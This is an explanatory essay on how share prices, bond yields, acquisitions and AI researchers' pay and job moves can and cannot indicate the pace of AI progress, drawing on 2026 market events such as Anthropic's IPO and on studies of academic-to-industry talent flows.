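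Some investors base their decisions on the pace of progress. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has said that many of the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at about the current pace, and that an unexpected wall could cause a financial crash. He considers a wall unlikely. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* also reports two opposing views of the investment. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia thinks that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could justify the amount planned for the next decade. The analyst Benedict Evans argues that investors can expect large profits from changes in advertising, search and software without believing in AGI. If Evans is right, high valuations are compatible with modest expectations about capability.

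### The markets in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares. The table's estimates up to the first day's close, except the offer price, are from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The last value is from finanzen.at's *Anthropic or SpaceX* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
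| Early October | – | up to $2 trillion |
| Late October, after a briefing on its finances | – | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| After 5 November | – | $1.2–1.3 trillion |
| Offer price | $83 | about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, highest price | $115 | just over $2 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |

The October fall followed news about sales. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that executives held the briefing partly to calm investors after revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue was still growing quickly. Pejic puts it at about $17 billion for that quarter, while WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives $16.3 billion for the whole first half of the year. METR estimates that over the same months Anthropic was improving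 its models about twice as fast as before.

The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, the day METR published that estimate, and lost $2.5 trillion in value. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that investors were reacting to the Democratic Party's victory in the midterm elections. They feared restrictions on data centres, and UBS analysts thought about 30% of the capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028 could be at risk. Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds* reports that the incoming governor of Texas, which has 27% of the country's planned capacity, had promised to stop approving data centres until the state passed new protections.

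These fears were reasonable, since fewer data centres would mean lower profits for chip makers and perhaps slower AI progress in 2028. But the fall in prices was not evidence against METR's measurement, which was of models that Anthropic had already trained.

Nvidia's shares moved even more sharply, for reasons less related to research. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct. The shares fell 14.3% during the day but closed only 4.3% lower, according to Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026). They lost nearly 23% the following week, which ended with the release of the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, and the shares rose 31%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) gives the closing price. Gulf News' *Nvidia stock surges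 33% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (2026) also credits strong earnings and a wider recovery, but the earnings had come out six days earlier.

A week later Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. If share prices measured capability, Anthropic's should have fallen. However, Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, and Pejic attributes part of the week's gain to the company's inclusion in a major share index. The price alone can't show whether investors welcomed the delay, the rumoured breakthrough or the extra demand from funds.

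Index funds buy a company's shares because it is in the index, whatever their managers think of its models. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that one research firm expected such funds to buy, by the end of the year, up to 30% of the shares Anthropic had offered. In Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), Sam Grelck of Truist saw the listing as a sign of investors' appetite and declined to treat it as a verdict on AI. His reading is more accurate than that of an investment manager quoted by Khaleej Times, who called that week "a referendum on AI". Truist had found that more than half of 32 very large listings lost at least 50% at some point in their first year.

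OpenAI's valuation also fell while its models were improving. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand was weak and it cut the round to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to the German investor site Aktiencheck in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Pejic attributes the weak demand to OpenAI's finances. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies use different accounting. Investors could think highly of GPT-6 Astra and still prefer shares in a rival that loses less money.

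### What interest rates might reveal

Interest rates could be a better guide than share prices to what investors expect from AI, as Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already include what investors know. Faster growth raises a company's expected profits, but it also tends to raise the return that investors require, so its effect on share prices is unclear. In the formula above, adding one percentage point to both r and g leaves the value unchanged.

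Chow and his colleagues look at real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Lenders would then demand more to part with their money, so real rates should rise whether investors expect a very good outcome or a very bad one. A standard formula for the rate is:

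r = ρ + δ + θg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 30% a year, a common definition of transformative AI, it would be 31%. If investors were certain that such growth would occur in the last ten of the next 30 years, the 30-year average rate would be about nine percentage points higher than without it.

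Real yields on 30-year US government bonds were about 1.5% when Chow and his colleagues wrote. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years, or else that bonds were badly mispriced. By 2025 the yields had risen to about 2.5%, and US interest rates climbed again in the late summer of 2026. These increases fit their argument, but government borrowing and the money needed for data centres could also have caused them. The one-percentage-point rise in yields is also much smaller than the rise that widespread belief in explosive growth would cause.

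The argument depends on who expects to get richer. If people think that AI will take their jobs and that the owners of a few companies will receive most of the gains, they may save more, which lowers interest rates. Traders who believe in rapid AI progress may also lack the money to move the government bond market, which is very large, or may not want to wait years to be proved right. Chow and his colleagues reply that such traders would profit as soon as other investors agreed with them, even if the technology had not yet arrived.

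In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this would mean that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or had come to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. The release of a better AI model seems unlikely to have made investors expect less from AI, unless they had hoped for something better still. Because there were so few releases, other economic news in the same weeks could also have influenced the result.

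## What competition for researchers shows

Several of the best-known acquisitions were mainly ways to hire people, and companies also compete for researchers directly with salaries and shares. Pay may in some ways be a better guide to the pace of progress than acquisitions, because companies make far more job offers and the managers making them often know the research well. But outsiders rarely learn the true amounts, and pay also depends on how many qualified people there are and how much profit their work can bring.

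### From Facebook's laboratory to OpenAI's tax filing

In December 2013, Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University to direct a new AI laboratory. He kept a part-time post at the university, according to his announcement, reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013). Baidu, the Chinese search company, made Andrew Ng of Stanford its chief scientist in May 2014. In early 2015, Uber took about 40 researchers and engineers from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University to work on self-driving cars. Facebook opened laboratories near the universities where it recruited because, as LeCun told Fortune (2018), "you have to get the talent where it is".

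Some of the first reliable figures on AI researchers' pay came from OpenAI, which had to publish its tax filing because it was a non-profit. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reports that in 2016 OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million, Ian Goodfellow more than $800,000 for about ten months, and Pieter Abbeel $425,000 for about half a year, including signing bonuses. OpenAI had 52 employees, and these three received roughly two fifths of what it spent on pay and benefits. The figures probably understate market pay, since OpenAI couldn't offer shares and Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times as high.

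### Meta's offers of 2025

In 2025 Meta began recruiting for a "superintelligence" team, after a lukewarm reception for its Llama 4 model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, called this dishonest at a staff meeting. But in the leaked remarks that Siegler quotes, Bosworth also said that a small number of leadership roles "command a premium", and that the $100 million was made up of "all these different things" and was not a sign-on bonus. He thus disputed Altman's description of the offers, and the number of people who had received them, more clearly than the amount.

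The other well-known figures come from journalists' reports. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), Fortune (2025) and Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer* summarise these reports.

| Reported offer | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonus | OpenAI staff | Meta denied the bonuses but confirmed high pay for a few leaders |
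| $200 million over several years | Ruoming Pang of Apple | joined Meta; amount unconfirmed |
| $250 million over four years | Matt Deitke, aged 24 | joined Meta; amount unconfirmed |
| up to $300 million over four years | top researchers | unconfirmed |
| $1.5 billion | Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab | Meta called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

Meta's offers drew several senior people from OpenAI, which raised its own pay in response. But Meta was trying to catch up, as SpaceX was when it bought Cursor, so the offers are weak evidence about the pace of progress.

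Pay for AI researchers remained very unequal in 2026. That May, Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimated annual pay at roughly $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million for most researchers at frontier companies and more than $30 million for a few stars. The last estimate is only as reliable as the news reports it is based on.

By late 2026 the stock market was also changing the value of some researchers' pay. Anthropic shares worth $1 million at the November offer price were worth $1.28 million at the end of that month, without any decision by Anthropic to pay more.

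### From universities to companies

Professors' moves into companies are better documented than their pay. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn to track when AI professors at North American universities joined or founded companies. They found 211 full or partial departures between 2004 and 2018, with one in 2004, 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon lost the most, 16, all of them tenured.

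These counts are too low, because the LinkedIn sample included only about 71% of the AI professors at the four universities Gofman and Jin checked. They also leave out research staff and engineers, including many of the people Uber hired.

The departures seem to have harmed the next generation of start-ups. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before a group of students graduated were one standard deviation higher, about 5% fewer of those students founded AI companies, and their companies raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, probably because the students had already learned from the professors. *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) also found no measurable effect when a university hired a replacement with similar credentials. Heavy recruitment may therefore speed up research at companies now but slow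 the field later, by leaving fewer experts to teach.

Pay seems to have responded to the rise of deep learning. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States with Census records of their earnings. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, with the steep rise starting around the time of AlexNet. The top 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. This is good evidence that a breakthrough can raise pay, but AlexNet's results were public before pay rose. Pay is also of little use for telling whether research moved faster in 2017 than in 2015, because top industry pay grew by an average of about 6% a year while the compute used in training grew several-fold a year.

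Recruitment also makes research harder to observe. Researchers who left universities for industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who moved between universities, and took out many more patents. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates that moves to six large technology firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year. An outsider who judges progress by counting papers could therefore conclude that it has slowed when companies are just publishing less of their research.

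The flow of new AI doctoral graduates has changed direction more recently. Stanford HAI gives these numbers for the United States and Canada.

| First job | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 76 | 280 | 288 |
| University | 72 | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Share going to companies | 49% | 77% | 65% |

The share of new doctorates going to companies fell because universities hired more of them. Company hiring stayed about flat in the two years before the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024. The table covers all kinds of companies, though, and frontier laboratories employ only some of these graduates.

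### What high pay reveals

High pay shows that employers expect a few people to add a great deal of value and cannot find enough of them. Such people were already scarce in 2018, when the Canadian laboratory Element AI estimated that 22,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research. That was about twice as many as a year earlier, but Metz quotes an employer who thought demand was growing even faster.

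The best researchers can earn far more than their colleagues without being far better. Epoch AI explains this with the "superstar effect", described by the economist Sherwin Rosen, which arises when one person's work can reach a huge market and hiring more people doesn't make up for lower quality. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten large experiments, and a very good researcher would get useful results from two of them and a star from three. Hiring a second very good researcher may not help, since they would probably find the same two results. If the third result improves a product with almost a billion users, the company can afford to pay the star far more than 50% above a very good researcher's salary.

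Spending on chips has a similar effect. Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $72 billion that Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2025. If he made that equipment 0.1% more productive, the gain would cover his pay. This would be true even if AI were progressing slowly, as long as the company had already decided to buy the equipment.

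Some of the money also buys things other than research ability. A new employee may know the results of expensive experiments that a rival never published, and a famous one attracts other applicants. Employers can also misjudge whom to hire. Miserocchi and her colleagues compared authors whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected despite similar ratings. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm over the next one to three years by two to six percentage points. Acceptance is partly luck for borderline papers, so companies were probably competing for visible researchers as well as the most able ones.

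A star may also do less well without former colleagues. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes research on financial analysts, whose performance changed little if they moved with their teammates. This gives Meta a reason to recruit several people from OpenAI at once. It also casts doubt on whether a researcher's pay measures what they can do alone.

### Why pay can rise while progress slows

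An employer can profitably pay a researcher up to the value they add, which depends on how many advances they make and how much each is worth. In this hypothetical example, advances become harder to make, while a growing market makes each one more valuable.

| | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 160 |
| Work needed for one advance | 10 researcher-years | 20 researcher-years |
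| Advances per year | 10 | 8 |
| Value of one advance | $10 million | $60 million |
| Value added per researcher | $1 million | $3 million |

Progress has slowed by a fifth, but companies can now pay researchers three times as much and employ 60% more of them. Pay rose because the value of each advance grew faster than the difficulty of making it. The growing difficulty of research, which Bloom and colleagues documented in other industries, would not have raised pay on its own. If each advance were still worth $10 million, the value added per researcher would have halved.

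Competition can raise the value of an advance even when the market stays the same size. Suppose two companies with equally good models split yearly profits of $20 billion, and a company with a one-month lead would get 60%. The lead is worth an extra $2 billion a year to that company. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a one-month lead is about 1.2 points, and at half that pace it is about 0.6 points. If customers choose the better model regardless of the size of the gap, a researcher who can secure the lead is worth the same at either pace.

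### Researchers who leave

Leaving a job can reveal more about a researcher's beliefs than accepting a high salary, because people who leave often give up money or influence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces how staff from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, spread to the other frontier companies. Two inventors of the Transformer left Google a year before ChatGPT was released. Noam Shazeer left in October 2021 to found Character.AI, and Ashish Vaswani left in November to co-found Adept. Their departures suggested that well-informed people saw opportunities in language models that Google wasn't pursuing. Shazeer and Vaswani were right about the technology, although both start-ups ended up in licence-and-hire deals.

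LeCun later left Meta to build world models instead of language models. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 to pursue other methods and founded Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, he said that an "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research, but he expected systems that learn as well as people within 5 to 20 years. A researcher can therefore doubt the main method and still expect fast progress overall.

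Both men had other reasons to leave. Sutskever had taken part in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. LeCun left after Meta had reorganised its AI research around its new team. He had publicly criticised language models for years while working there, so his departure revealed little new about his opinions.

Money also affects the beliefs people express after a move. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at a reported $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product. Those investors and the company's founders gain if others come to think that the established laboratories have chosen the wrong method. Employees who own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic have the opposite incentive.

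Even a refusal to move is hard to interpret. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* attributes the refusal by Thinking Machines' staff to their mission and autonomy. But investors had valued the company at $12 billion, or $240 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. Although investors owned part of the company, the founders may have had good financial reasons to stay. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later.

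A fair test would count everyone who moves, including sceptics who join a language-model company, not only the famous researchers who leave one. The count will be especially hard to interpret in 2027, when Anthropic's employees may be able to sell more of their shares and some may leave because they no longer need a salary.

### When AI does part of the research

Companies can now expand their research without hiring. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents per day. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than half of what Epoch AI estimates an ordinary researcher at a frontier company earns. Hiring figures alone would not have shown the acceleration at Anthropic, where, according to Cotra, the human workforce kept growing at roughly its old rate.

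AI could reduce demand for some researchers and increase it for others. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, though AI may not be the only cause. Epoch AI expects the best-paid researchers to earn even more, because good judgement becomes more valuable when one person directs many agents. That prediction fits Anthropic's report that Claude is weak at choosing goals.

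If AI systems learned to choose goals well, the effect on pay could reverse. A company could run many copies of a system with a star researcher's judgement, so that judgement would no longer be scarce. The highest salaries might then fall while AI was progressing faster than ever before.

A drop in hiring could therefore mean that AI had taken over much of the work or that companies had run out of money or ideas. Data on research compute would help distinguish these explanations. If AI were replacing researchers, total research compute should keep growing while staff numbers fell. In a slump, both should eventually stop growing. Compute per researcher would be a poor guide because it can also rise in a slump, if companies dismiss staff but keep their chips.
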